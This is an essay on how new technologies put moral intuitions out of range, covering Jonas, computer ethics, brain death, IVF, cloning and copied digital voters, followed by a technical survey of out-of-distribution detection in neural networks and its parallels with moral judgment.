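The philosopher Hans Jonas (1973), in *Technology and Responsibility*, argued that modern technology had changed the nature of human action, and that ethics had to change with it. He began with a chorus from Sophocles' *Antigone* that marvels at human cleverness. In the chorus, people plough the earth year after year and net the creatures of the sea, but the earth stays "unwearied" and the sea stays full. If people can't do nature lasting harm, they need only skill in dealing with it and can reserve morality for how they treat one another.

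Jonas thought that all earlier ethics shared this picture, took human nature as fixed, and assumed that the good or harm in an act shows up close to it in time and place. Nobody blamed a person for the remote effects of a well-meant and careful act. Kant could therefore claim that people need only ordinary intelligence, and no science, to know what they ought to do.

According to Jonas, these conditions no longer held. The effects of technology spread across the planet and far into the future, and many are irreversible. They also accumulate, so each person acts in a situation that earlier acts have already altered, and for such situations "the lessons of experience are powerless". Suppose a fisherman has learned from three generations of his family that fish stocks recover even when everyone catches as much as they can. If the fleet has grown a hundredfold in the meantime, that lesson comes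 from conditions that no longer exist.

Jonas added that people had become objects of their own technology. His examples were drugs and electrodes that control behavior, genetic design, and treatments that slow aging. Nobody had ever needed to decide how long human beings should live, because nobody could change it. If people lived much longer, they would have to have fewer children to keep the population steady, and someone would have to judge whether longer lives were worth having few young people in the world.

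He proposed a new basic duty, to act only in ways compatible with the lasting survival of genuine human life. He argued that Kant's test could not supply this duty. Kant asks whether a person could will, without contradiction, that everyone act on the same principle. But there is no contradiction in the thought that humanity will end one day, or that people now alive will be happy at the expense of those who come later.

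Jonas overstates how completely earlier ethics has failed. He admits that justice, charity and honesty still hold in daily life. His history is also too simple. Less than a century after Sophocles, Plato's *Critias* compared the eroded hills of Attica to the bones of a body wasted by disease, so at least one Greek had noticed that land could be worn out. And anyone who knows that it is wrong to poison a neighbor's well already has a principle that condemns poisoning an ocean, though they may not know that an ocean can be poisoned. Jonas's case for a new principle is stronger when the question is whether there should be any future people at all, since people who never exist cannot be wronged.

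Jonas offers little hope that people will recognize unprecedented moral situations early. He says that nobody suspected how vulnerable nature was until the damage had begun to appear, and that the power to act grows faster than the ability to predict the results. He concluded that recognizing one's own ignorance had become a duty. People can sometimes do this before any damage appears, for example when they know that they can't say where a chemical goes after it leaves the factory.

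### Old problems in new forms

In *What Is Computer Ethics?* (1985), the philosopher James Moor described two problems that can arise when computers give people new choices. There may be a *policy vacuum*, in which no rule for the situation exists or the existing rules seem inadequate. Behind it there is often a conceptual muddle. For example, lawmakers who want to protect computer programs can't choose a policy until they decide whether a program is the expression of an idea, which copyright traditionally protects, a process, which patents protect, or something like a bare idea, which nobody owns. By contrast, a burglar who steals office computers raises neither problem, because this is ordinary theft.

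Moor also noticed that people's questions change as a technology spreads. At first they ask how well computers count votes. But during the 1984 American presidential election, television networks used computers to announce the winner while people in more than half the states were still voting. The question then became what a fair election is, and whether some people should know the outcome before they vote. When people go from asking how well a tool does a job to asking what the job is, something they had taken for granted about the job has probably changed.

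A dispute followed over whether such problems are new. The philosopher Deborah Johnson (2001), in *Sorting Out the Uniqueness of Computer-Ethical Issues*, called them "new species of traditional moral issues". She argued that they always concern something familiar, such as privacy, harm or property, and that people could not otherwise recognize them as moral issues. But she did not think people could simply apply the old norms, because those norms "presupposed a world instrumented in a different way". Technology changes what she calls the instrumentation of action, meaning the physical events through which people do things. For example, spoken words vanish unless somebody remembers them, while the same words in an e-mail last until somebody deletes them.

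Her e-mail example is an out-of-range case that looks ordinary. People learn from conversations that leave no record how freely they can gossip. Someone who types a joke about a colleague to an old friend feels that he is chatting, and that feeling gives him no warning that he has made a permanent record.

In *Is Computer Ethics Unique?*, Walter Maner (1996) argued that computing creates some moral problems that would not otherwise exist. By his test, a problem is unique to computing if nobody can find a satisfactory analogy for it, meaning a case that involves another kind of machine and from which people can transfer their moral intuitions to the problem.

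One of Maner's examples is a hospital computer system in Washington, D.C., that stored the number of days since January 1, 1900, in a space too small for any number above 32,767. On September 19, 1989, the count reached 32,768 and the whole system broke down. Maner rejects the analogy to a car's odometer, which returns to zero when it runs out of digits, because the car's brakes and engine keep working. The mechanical difference is real, but it hardly creates a new moral problem. A failed boiler can also close a hospital, and the duty to check equipment that patients depend on is much older than computers.

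Copying software is a better example. An administrator at Brown University reportedly said that software piracy was ethically indistinguishable from shoplifting. Maner replies that a shoplifter deprives the shop of an item, whereas a person who copies a program leaves the owner with everything he had. Photocopying was slightly different because each copy was worse than the last. If people condemn theft partly because the victim loses the use of something and partly because its maker deserves to be paid, the first reason does not apply to copying, but the person who copies may still owe the maker payment.

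Moor and Maner both discuss a programmer who steals tiny sums from bank accounts. In Maner's version, he takes half a cent a month from each of 100,000 accounts, which gives him $6,000 a year and costs each customer six cents. Maner sees this as a new kind of stealing, in which no victim loses anything that matters to them. Moor, whose programmer skims fractions of a cent left over from interest payments, calls it an ordinary case of stealing that raises new questions about detection. Moor seems right that it is ordinary stealing, since the programmer takes money that belongs to others. But Maner's description explains why the crime might not *feel* like theft to the programmer, since most people's aversion to stealing comes from cases where the victim minds the loss.

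Johnson sorts problems by the values at stake, while Maner sorts them by whether intuitions transfer, so they can both be right about the same case. Maner's question is more useful for noticing when an intuition no longer applies. But his test is unreliable, because whether someone finds an analogy depends on their imagination, and as Goodman showed, any two things are alike in some way. Johnson asks whether an e-mail is more like a letter, a postcard or a telephone call, each of which carries different expectations of privacy. Choosing the postcard because strangers can read both on the way is informative, since privacy depends on who can read a message. Choosing the letter because both begin with "Dear" would not help settle what privacy to expect.

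### Claims of novelty as stock arguments

Debates about new technologies tend to follow a pattern. Scientists and companies present a technology as revolutionary, because novelty attracts money and allies. Critics agree that it is new and infer that nobody knows what harm it will do. The promoters then reverse their position and argue that it is not so new.

Nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of molecules, went through each of these stages. In 2004 an American trade official promised that it would help the blind see and the deaf hear. When people began to worry about the health effects of very small particles, supporters replied that soot and diesel exhaust had always contained them. Supporters of genetic modification likewise point to centuries of animal breeding, and supporters of cloning to identical twins. Critics can also reverse this argument and say that if tiny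 manufactured particles deserve investigation, perhaps diesel exhaust always did.

Since people say "this is unprecedented" and "we have seen this before" whenever it helps their side, neither statement is strong evidence. Some invented figures show how weak it can be. Suppose that 20 percent of new technologies really do put some moral intuition out of range, and that somebody calls the technology unprecedented in 90 percent of those cases and in 80 percent of the others. The probability that a technology described this way is one of the 20 percent is

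(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.8) = 0.18 / 0.82, or about 22 percent.

The claim has raised it by two percentage points.

A claim that a technology raises a new moral problem is more credible when the person making it has something to lose by making it. In 1974, molecular biologists called for a voluntary halt to some of their own experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different sources. They stood to lose time and discoveries by saying that the risks were unknown. But a scientist may also hope that a voluntary pause will prevent a stricter law, so it is better to ask anyone who claims or denies novelty which of the conditions that shaped our intuitions has changed.

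### The ventilator and the definition of death

For most of history, people did not need to decide whether death was the end of the heartbeat or of the brain, because each soon followed the other. The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Death Committee Called Callous* cites the definition in Black's Law Dictionary of 1891, which doctors, families and judges could all rely on. Under that definition, a person may be considered dead when breathing and heartbeat stop.

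Mechanical ventilators came into use in the early 1950s and kept patients' hearts going by pumping air into their lungs. Some of these patients showed no brain activity, but they were warm and had a pulse, which nurses and relatives had learned to take as signs of a living person who needed care.

*Moral Uncertainty in Technomoral Change* (Nickel, Kudina and van de Poel, 2022) traces how doctors came to doubt the existing definition of death. In 1955 the neurologist C. Miller Fisher met comatose patients and, as he put it, "we had no language to describe them". In 1957 anesthesiologists asked Pope Pius XII what to do. He replied that it was up to doctors to define death clearly, and two American newspapers drew opposite conclusions from his statement. Meanwhile, surgeons had begun to transplant kidneys and needed to know when they could take organs from a donor. Participants at an international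 symposium in 1966 could not agree on whether to redefine death.

*A Definition of Irreversible Coma* (1968), by a committee at Harvard Medical School, proposed irreversible coma as a new criterion for death. It cited the burden on patients, families and hospitals when a heart keeps beating in someone whose brain is beyond repair, and the trouble that obsolete criteria were causing. Time magazine reported that the World Medical Association, meeting in Sydney with members from 28 nations, adopted remarkably similar guidelines at the same time but could not agree on a precise definition of death.

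The doctors closest to this case recognized it early. They could examine a patient who showed only one of two signs of life that had always occurred together, so they did not need a theory of ethics or a measure of their own certainty. An engineer who understood the machine might even have predicted this before anyone used it, since a pump does not depend on the patient's brain.

People who noticed that the old criterion had failed still had to decide what should replace it. Doctors faced separate questions about when to stop treatment, what a flat recording of brain waves meant, and when surgeons could remove organs. Someone might reasonably have said that a doctor may switch off the ventilator without saying that the patient is already dead. The committee's definition settled several of these questions together. Surgeons could still take vital organs only from the dead, but the word "dead"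 now covered more people, so a moral decision looked like a medical one. Johnson makes a similar point about software, which lawmakers partly defined by deciding how to treat it. Philosophers and theologians soon attacked the Harvard committee, as the Crimson reported. De Georgia, in *History of brain death as death*, finds that doctors worldwide have widely accepted brain death but that many controversies remain unsettled.

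Philosophers of technology now call it *conceptual disruption* when an invention leaves people unsure how to classify something. They may have no concept for it, or two that give conflicting answers. The ventilated patient is an example of the second, because he counted as alive if judged by his pulse but dead if judged by his brain.

### Who becomes uncertain, and when

Nickel and colleagues compared the ventilator with the contraceptive pill and the home pregnancy test. They were responding to an earlier theory that people follow moral routines without noticing them until a technology disturbs them. They object that routines can also change without such a disturbance, much as a person who moves from the country to the city picks up new habits. Because nothing alerts people to this kind of change, a society could adopt a worse practice as easily as a better one.

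In all three cases, the people who had to decide whether to use the technology became uncertain first. Doctors argued about whether the pill was a medical treatment, since most women took it for social reasons. Nickel and colleagues found that people further from the technology more often took sides in a controversy than tried to work out what to do. That is a reason to ask nurses and patients what puzzles them before turning to newspaper coverage.

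Written records of uncertainty begin up to several years after each technology appeared. The delay may partly reflect who kept records, since a nurse's private doubts in 1952 would have left little trace. Some of the evidence is also thin because it describes puzzlement that wasn't moral. One man recalls that when his wife handed him a home pregnancy test, he sniffed it because he had no idea what it was.

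When carmakers used software to cheat on emissions tests, the technology was new and the public was angry, but few people were unsure what to think, because cheating was already familiar. Uncertainty therefore distinguishes this case from the ventilator better than newness does.

But uncertainty has drawbacks. *Disruptive Innovation and Moral Uncertainty* (Nickel, 2020) considers the view that moral uncertainty is always harmful because it keeps people from knowing what they and others are obliged to do. A doctor who is unsure whether his patient is alive is worse placed than one who has a sound rule, but better placed than one who confidently applies a rule that no longer works.

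### Test-tube babies, cloning and repugnance

A patient on a ventilator looked much like any other unconscious patient, but in vitro fertilization (IVF) was obviously new. Doctors fertilize an egg outside the body and place the embryo in the womb. When Louise Brown, the first child conceived this way, was born in England in 1978, some people saw her as a miracle and others as a monster. It was harder to judge whether the strangeness of IVF mattered morally.

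The American physician and bioethicist Leon Kass believes that strong repugnance can be a guide in such cases. He argued this in his 1997 essay *The Wisdom of Repugnance*, published a few months after Scottish scientists announced that they had produced Dolly, a cloned sheep. Kass conceded that revulsion is not an argument, and that people now calmly accept some things that once revolted them. But he held that in crucial cases repugnance expresses a wisdom that people cannot fully put into words through reason. Few people can give an adequate argument for their horror at father-daughter incest or eating human flesh, and he thought this did not discredit the horror.

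Greene's No Cognitive Miracles Principle implies that a quick emotional response deserves less trust when nobody has experience of the problem. Kass's examples of incest and cannibalism do not really meet this challenge, because both are ancient, and individuals and cultures have had ample opportunity to learn what they lead to. Nobody had any experience of human cloning, so a person who recoiled from it was probably reacting to whatever it most resembled in his mind, such as a factory or a horror film.

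IVF provides a partial test, because it once provoked a similar reaction and its results are now known. Kass himself opposed it in the early 1970s, partly because nobody could know beforehand whether the procedure would injure the child. People normally take for granted that conceiving a child won't injure it, but with IVF this was a reasonable worry. After more than ten million births, most people regard IVF as an ordinary, if grueling, treatment. Insofar as the repugnance was a warning that the children would be damaged or unloved, it was mistaken.

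Acceptance alone doesn't prove that, because people can also get used to things that are wrong. Promoters of a technology sometimes count on this and wait for the objections to fade. When the Netherlands banned the creation of embryos for research, its law provided for a review after five years to see whether moral views had changed. Such a review might measure only habit. The acceptance of IVF is meaningful because it came with evidence about what people had feared. Objections that this evidence didn't address remain. The Catholic Church still rejects IVF and objects that clinics discard embryos, which they do whether or not the children born are healthy.

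Kass also gave reasons against cloning, which are more useful than his repugnance because other people can examine them. He argued that a cloned child would be her parent's later twin, which would confuse family relations. Her parents would also have chosen her genes to match an existing person's and might treat her as their product. Identical twins show that sharing genes does no harm in itself, but they grow up together, so neither faces expectations set by the other's earlier life. A simpler objection was that the method was too unreliable to try on people, whatever anyone felt about cloning, because Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts.

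Repugnance may have been useful in prompting people to look for these reasons. But people felt the same repugnance about IVF, where the fear for the children turned out to be mistaken, so the feeling doesn't show whether a fear is justified. The decisive evidence about IVF existed only because some parents had used it before that evidence was available.

### Copied voters

Democracies count one vote for each adult, which gives every person an equal say and prevents anyone from increasing their own. The rule has always done both because raising another voter takes about eighteen years, and the child may well vote differently from the parent.

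Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, ask what would happen to existing norms if some persons were software. They assume that a suitably designed machine could be conscious and have interests that matter in their own right. Such a mind could be copied as fast as the hardware allowed. *Ideas wanted*, an earlier post on the forum Less Wrong, asked what happens to the slogan "one person, one vote" when one person can turn into many.

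If 520,000 voters favor one candidate and 480,000 favor her opponent, a single supporter of the opponent could win the election for his side by making 40,001 copies of himself, which would bring its total to 520,001 votes. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that the creator of such copies might have to share his voting power with them, so that each of the 40,002 would have 1/40,002 of a vote.

This stops anyone from buying an election with copies, but it gives up equality between voters. Treating the group as one voter may seem fair on the day of copying, but forty years later the copies may have different jobs, friends and politics, and each will live under the same laws as everyone else. It would be hard to justify to one of them why her vote counts for a forty-thousandth of her neighbor's. Shulman and Bostrom also note that it may be unclear whether an exact copy is a new person or another instance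 of the old one, which fits Moor's description of a conceptual muddle behind a policy vacuum.

The same problem arises for welfare payments. If every mind received an equal basic income, a fast-growing population of digital copies could push the payment below what a human needs to survive. If officials instead spent the money where it bought the most life, it would go to the minds that were cheapest to run, perhaps paying for a year of digital life rather than a day of human life.

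Proposals to change the rules for unfamiliar beings have an ugly history, and Shulman and Bostrom ask whether favoring humans would be akin to a doctrine of racial supremacy. As a check, they suggest imagining that humans could also reproduce very quickly, for instance by pouring garden waste into a machine that produced a baby every few minutes. Societies would presumably limit the machine's use or require parents to show that they could support the children. If a restriction would be acceptable for such humans, the reason for it is the rapid reproduction and not a prejudice against machines. The check keeps the rapid reproduction but removes the unfamiliarity of the beings, because the two are easy to confuse.

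*Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) concludes that it would not always be appropriate to apply current human norms to minds so different from ours. That leaves open which norms would not apply. People have the same reason not to torture a digital mind that can suffer as they have not to torture a human being, however many copies of it exist.

Voting rules assume that minds cannot be copied, and people have noticed this before any country has had to count the votes of copied minds. Anyone who knows what software is can describe copying in advance and ask which rules depend on its being impossible. The prediction that copying would undermine those rules may still be wrong in its details, or irrelevant if nobody builds such minds. Other assumptions are harder to identify beforehand. A family that bought a refrigerator in 1950 could have thought hard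 about everything it does without thinking to ask whether its refrigerant would damage the ozone layer.

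## How machine learning detects inputs unlike its training data

A program that labels photographs learns from examples in a fixed list of categories, such as cats, trucks and airplanes. It has no label for a bicycle, so it gives a photograph of one a label from that list. Its builders would prefer it to flag the photograph as an *out-of-distribution input*, meaning one drawn from a different source than the training data. Researchers can count how often such flags are right, but nobody has managed to do this for warnings in moral judgment.

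### A score and a threshold

*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual procedure. A detector computes a score *S*(*x*) for each input *x*, which should be high for familiar inputs and low for unfamiliar ones. Users choose a threshold λ, and the program answers if *S*(*x*) is at least λ and flags the input otherwise. Users don't know what unfamiliar inputs will turn up, so they normally set λ using only familiar examples, often so that 95 percent of them pass.

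Researchers mostly report two measures of how well a detector works. The *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen familiar input scores higher than a randomly chosen foreign one. Suppose three familiar photographs score 9, 8 and 6, and two foreign ones score 7 and 3. The familiar photograph scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A detector that guesses gets 0.5, and a perfect one gets 1.

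The other measure is the share of foreign inputs that pass when λ is set so that 95 percent of familiar ones pass and the other 5 percent are false alarms. It is usually called the false positive rate at 95 percent true positive rate. "Positive" here means familiar, so a false positive is a foreign input that passes as familiar. This report calls the measure the *miss rate*.

### Confidence far from the training data

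Most classifiers report a confidence along with each label, and a low confidence might seem to be all the warning anyone needs. A classifier first computes a number for each label, called a *logit*, and then turns the logits into probabilities with the *softmax* function. If the logits are *f*₁ to *f*ₖ, the probability of the first label is

exp(*f*₁) / (exp(*f*₁) + … + exp(*f*ₖ)).

The probabilities always add up to 1, so the formula divides all the confidence among the listed labels and leaves nothing for "none of these".

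Suppose a program tells cats from dogs by a few body measurements, and its logits are weighted sums of those measurements with no constant added. For one animal, the logit for "dog" is 1 and the logit for "cat" is −1, so the confidence in "dog" is 2.718 / (2.718 + 0.368), or about 0.88. If every measurement is five times as large, the logits are 5 and −5, and the confidence in "dog" rises above 0.9999, even though the training data contains nothing like this creature.

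Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that the same thing happens in ReLU networks, a very common kind of neural network. Each unit in these networks passes on a positive signal unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. This divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and inside each region every logit is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. A straight line outward from zero eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From there on, the gaps between the logits grow in proportion to the distance. So for almost any input *x* and any ε greater than 0, the network labels some multiple of *x* with a confidence of at least 1 − ε.

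The theorem requires that no two labels have logits that grow at exactly the same rate within a region, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition. They point out that refusing to answer when confidence is low cannot help with these inputs, because the confidence is high. The theorem doesn't directly apply to photographs, because it concerns inputs that can grow without bound and pixel brightness is bounded. Networks do, however, give high confidence to many photographs unlike their training data.

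The problem also depends on the network's design. Hein and colleagues showed that in an older design, whose units respond only to inputs near particular training examples, confidence spreads evenly over the labels as an input moves away from the training data. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class to a network and proves that this prevents arbitrarily high confidence in the original labels far from the training data. Both results concern distance in the space of inputs, where a dog is not far from a cat and a request from a mad friend is not far from a request from a sane one.

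### Four detectors

The simplest detector uses the classifier's confidence in its top label, called the *maximum softmax probability*. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, observed that classifiers often "fail silently", giving wrong answers with high confidence. When they fed random noise to a network that reads handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91 percent. But its confidence in real digits was usually higher still, so the maximum softmax probability separated digits from noise with an AUROC of 0.90, even though it was misleading as a probability.

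Ranking inputs by the network's confidence was less effective at separating unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones when the unfamiliar inputs resembled the training data. One of Hendrycks and Gimpel's networks had learned to label parts of speech in *Wall Street Journal* articles. The AUROC was 0.80 for words from Twitter posts but only 0.61 for words from blogs, whose style is closer to a newspaper's. The network's average confidence on the blogs was 93 percent.

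Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that keeps information the softmax throws away. The softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Logits of 11 and 5 give a confidence of 0.998, and so do logits of 7 and 1. The *energy score* is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials,

*S*(*x*) = log(exp(*f*₁) + … + exp(*f*ₖ)),

which comes to about 11 for the first pair and 7 for the second. (Strictly, this is the negative of the energy.) Liu and colleagues give a real pair of this kind, in which a familiar photograph and a foreign picture of a house number had confidences of 1.0 and 0.99 but scores of 11.19 and 7.11. Across six foreign image collections, the energy score reduced the average miss rate from 51 to 33 percent.

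The energy score has Hein's problem too. It rises from 1.1 for the ordinary animal to 5.0 for the oversized creature, so the creature looks more familiar than the animal.

Other detectors ignore the logits and use the network's *features*, the list of numbers that its last inner layer computes before the logits. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, averaged the features of the training examples in each category and measured how far a new input lies from the nearest average. They used the *Mahalanobis distance*, which takes account of how much the features normally vary. If one feature has a standard deviation of 2 and another of 0.5, a difference of 4 in the first counts as much as a difference of 1 in the second. With *z* for the input's features, μ for the average of a category and Σ for the table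 of variances and covariances, the score is the largest value, over all categories, of

−(*z* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*z* − μ).

This assumes that each category forms a bell-shaped cloud around its average. Sun and colleagues tested the assumption and found that it failed, so they dropped it. They rescale all the feature vectors to the same length, and their *nearest-neighbor* score is the negative of the distance from the input to the *k*-th closest training example. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, they set *k* to 50.

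In one comparison, the Mahalanobis score missed 9 percent of the house numbers and 84 percent of the photographs in a collection of scenes. The nearest-neighbor score missed 28 percent of the house numbers and 48 percent of the scenes. On average over five collections, the nearest-neighbor score missed less, 29 percent against 38, but the older Mahalanobis score would have worked better for someone who expected house numbers.

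### Near and far shifts in current tests

These early results came mostly from images very different from the training data. *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification* (Genç and colleagues, 2026) explains that a standard benchmark now separates *far* inputs from *near* ones, which are closer to the familiar categories in meaning or appearance. Near inputs can be much harder to detect. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reports results for a detector that uses a model that matches images with words. When the familiar images were the hundred categories of CIFAR-100, the detector failed to flag 0.01 percent of handwritten digits and 60 percent of the photographs in CIFAR-10.

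ImageNet is a collection of photographs in a thousand categories. According to *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), the benchmark for ImageNet sorts other image collections into near and far by how hard they are to detect, because ImageNet's categories are too varied for a strict sorting by meaning. Detectors therefore do worse on the near collections partly because of how the groups were defined.

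*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) takes its near inputs from ImageNet's own labeling mistakes. Some of ImageNet's test photographs show things outside its thousand categories, such as a fish called the Denison barb that someone had labeled as an electric ray. People checking for exactly those categories had already mistaken these pictures for members of them. Annotators examined 2,597 doubtful photographs with the help of image searches and descriptions by a language model, and kept the 655 that they could all identify as something outside the categories. The researchers then tried 21 detectors on a strong image classifier. The table gives the best miss rate and the best AUROC that any of the detectors achieved on each collection of images from outside the categories.

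| Foreign collection | Place in the standard benchmark | Best miss rate | Best AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | far | 1.2% | 0.998 |
| OpenImage-O | far | 5.8% | 0.988 |
| Textures | far | 21.2% | 0.941 |
| NINCO | near | 16.9% | 0.967 |
| SSB-hard | near | 33.1% | 0.927 |
| IN1k-OOD | none | 48.2% | 0.833 |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | none | 65.0% | 0.842 |

Detectors recognize unfamiliar plants almost perfectly, but miss about two thirds of the images from ImageNet's own errors. The "far" textures are now harder than one of the "near" collections, so these labels don't reliably predict what will be difficult for a newer model. In the last two rows, the collection with the slightly better AUROC has a much worse miss rate, which shows why researchers report both measures. All these figures somewhat overstate how well the detectors would do in practice, because the researchers picked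 the best detector for each collection after seeing the results. A user who doesn't know what inputs are coming can't do that.

Another of their experiments helps to explain the failures. They gave eight models that match images with words a list of names for things outside the thousand categories, and counted a picture as foreign if it fit one of those names better than any familiar category. The average miss rate was 75 percent when the names came from a general dictionary, 59 percent when a language model suggested about 19,600 close relatives of the familiar categories, and 14 percent when the list held the correct names of the foreign objects. The models' features already contained most of the information needed to tell a Denison barb from an electric ray, but the detector needed someone to supply the foreign object's name.

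A more obvious remedy is to train a detector on some foreign examples. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, found that such detectors largely learn to recognize the particular foreign collection they were trained on. They fitted a simple detector on the features of networks trained on CIFAR-100. Its AUROC was 0.945 on new images from a foreign collection used in the fitting, but fell to 0.747 when they withheld that collection, below the 0.808 of a score that used no foreign examples. On ImageNet the fall was smaller, from 0.989 to 0.917, and the fitted detector still outperformed the score that used no foreign examples. Choosing a single constant on a separate validation collection did no harm on either benchmark. Limited use of foreign inputs may help to set a detector, but training it heavily on one kind can make it less reliable on others.

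Results on photographs also do not carry over to other subjects. In *MOOD*, Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng (2026) tested 15 detectors on networks that predict properties of materials, such as stiffness or refractive index. They trained each network without a group of materials, such as nitrides or cubic crystals, then tested whether the detectors could pick out that group. Over 264 combinations of property, network and missing group, the best detector had an average AUROC of 0.531, barely better than chance. In some combinations, a simple classifier trained on the correct answers could separate the missing group from the other materials almost perfectly, so the features contained a difference that the detectors had failed to use. In many others, that classifier also failed.

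### When likely does not mean typical

Researchers can also detect unfamiliar inputs without a classifier. They train a *generative model*, which learns how probable each input is under the training data, and flag the improbable ones. But Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, showed that models trained on the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10 assigned higher probability to pictures of house numbers than to photographs of the kind they were trained on. The models seemed to have captured low-level statistics of the images more than their subject matter.

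This can happen even when a model's probabilities are exactly right. If a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, the most likely single result of 100 tosses is 100 heads, which is about 11 million times as likely as any particular sequence of 60 heads and 40 tails. But there are so many mixed sequences that together they have almost all the probability, even though each one has very little. Anyone who saw 100 heads in a row would therefore conclude that someone had swapped the coin.

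Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a better generative model can be a worse detector. In their example, familiar inputs follow a bell curve centered on 0, and foreign ones follow a curve of the same width centered on 2. A model that matches the familiar curve exactly gives −2 and 2 the same suspicion score, although foreign inputs rarely fall near −2. Its AUROC is about 0.86. A badly wrong model, whose curve sits far to the left, gives larger numbers higher suspicion scores and has an AUROC of about 0.92. The right decision depends on the ratio between how common an input is among foreign cases and how common it is among familiar ones, but a detector based only on familiar cases has no measure of the former.

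### What familiar data cannot settle

In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), an extension of a 2022 conference paper, Fang, Li and colleagues asked whether any method could learn to detect foreign inputs from familiar data alone. They call detection *learnable* if some procedure, given enough familiar examples, gets arbitrarily close to the lowest error its class of rules allows, whatever the familiar and foreign sources are.

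There is a proof that no method can reliably detect foreign inputs if they may overlap with familiar ones in any way at all. Suppose that some inputs of type *x* occur in the training data. In one possible world no foreign input is of type *x*, and in another nearly all of them are. However much training data there is, it contains no foreign inputs, so it is the same in both worlds and any method must learn the same rule from it. If that rule accepts *x*, it misses nearly all foreign inputs in the second world, and if it flags *x*, it raises false alarms in the first.

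Fang and colleagues found a second obstacle even where familiar and foreign inputs never overlap. If the class of rules has limited flexibility but its rules can accept an unlimited number of different inputs, detection is again not learnable. Training examples are finite, so they leave gaps, and a foreign input may fall into any of them. For ordinary fully connected networks, detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital photographs meet that condition, but the number of possible photographs is so large that meeting it is of little practical help.

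These theorems rule out a guarantee that covers every situation, but detectors can still succeed in particular ones. Fang and colleagues also prove that detection is learnable under various restrictions, including for images whose subject and style differ clearly from the familiar ones, which fits the low miss rates on far collections. They conclude that people should design different detectors for different situations instead of expecting one to work everywhere. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) lets the number of examples needed vary from one situation to another, and several of the negative results become positive under this weaker standard.

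Li and colleagues make the more practical complaint that scores based on logits or features measure something other than whether an input comes from a different source. Logit scores measure how uncertain the network's choice of label is, and feature scores measure whether the input produces unusual activity inside the network. The researchers trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Its training hadn't required features that distinguish dogs from cats, so its internal representations of the two overlapped almost completely, and the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.537.

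A network can also be unsure how to label an image that resembles its training data. Many ordinary ImageNet photographs contain several of the things the network is trained to label, so it is rightly unsure which label to give. When Li and colleagues tested whether uncertainty scores could distinguish these photographs from ones unlike the training data, the scores had an AUROC of only about 0.6.

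Li and colleagues found that the usual fixes do not solve the problem of detecting unfamiliar inputs. One fix adds an "anything else" label and trains the network on examples of it. A network that had learned keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as its examples of anything else, flagged bottles and cans but did badly with hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. Another fix trains the network to be unsure about a large collection of outliers. This improved detection in most of their tests, but it cut accuracy by more than 10 percent on familiar things in altered form, such as noisy photographs. Larger networks do better because they learn more features. But even with the features of the largest network tested, which had trained on images from across the internet, a classifier that had seen the correct answers had an AUROC below 0.95 on a hard collection of unfamiliar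 images that resembled the familiar ones. The researchers treat that figure as a ceiling for any score based on those features.

Li and colleagues overstate their case when they call this whole approach to detection fundamentally flawed. A detector that misses 1 percent of unfamiliar plants is useful, even if it measures something slightly different from what its users want to know. Their argument is much stronger for unfamiliar inputs that resemble the training data, where the two differ most.

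### The parallel with moral judgment

Each part of a detector has a rough counterpart in moral judgment, though some of the matches are poor.

| In machine learning | In moral judgment | How close the match is |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The cases that formed an intuition | Close, but nobody has a record of a person's cases |
| Features | What a person notices about a case | Close |
| The label | The verdict that comes to mind | Loose, because people dispute which verdicts are right |
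| Softmax confidence | How sure the person feels | Close in its main weakness |
| Score and threshold | A warning sign, such as a friend's disagreement, and how much of it makes the person stop and think | Loose, because nobody has measured how often the signs are right |
| A test collection of foreign inputs | A set of cases that are known to be out of range | Mostly missing |

The parallel between networks and people holds best when they fail without warning. A softmax divides all its confidence among known labels, and a person who sees a situation only as a debt, a promise or a theft similarly leaves no room for "something else". Neither kind of confidence measures how well past experience covers the present case. The causes may differ. A network's confidence can grow because its logits keep growing as an input moves in a straight line away from the training data, while a model-free habit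 stays strong because it stores no record of why it used to work. Human confidence and the maximum softmax probability both still carry some information. Koriat's students were more often right when they felt surer, as long as the questions weren't deceptive.

Moral intuitions depend on features in almost the same way. The network trained on cats, trucks and airplanes did not need the features that distinguish dogs, and the man with the weapons never learned to notice whether owners were sane. If he considers only who owns the weapons and who is asking for them, the mad friend's request is about as typical as a request can be, and no score computed from those features could identify it as unusual.

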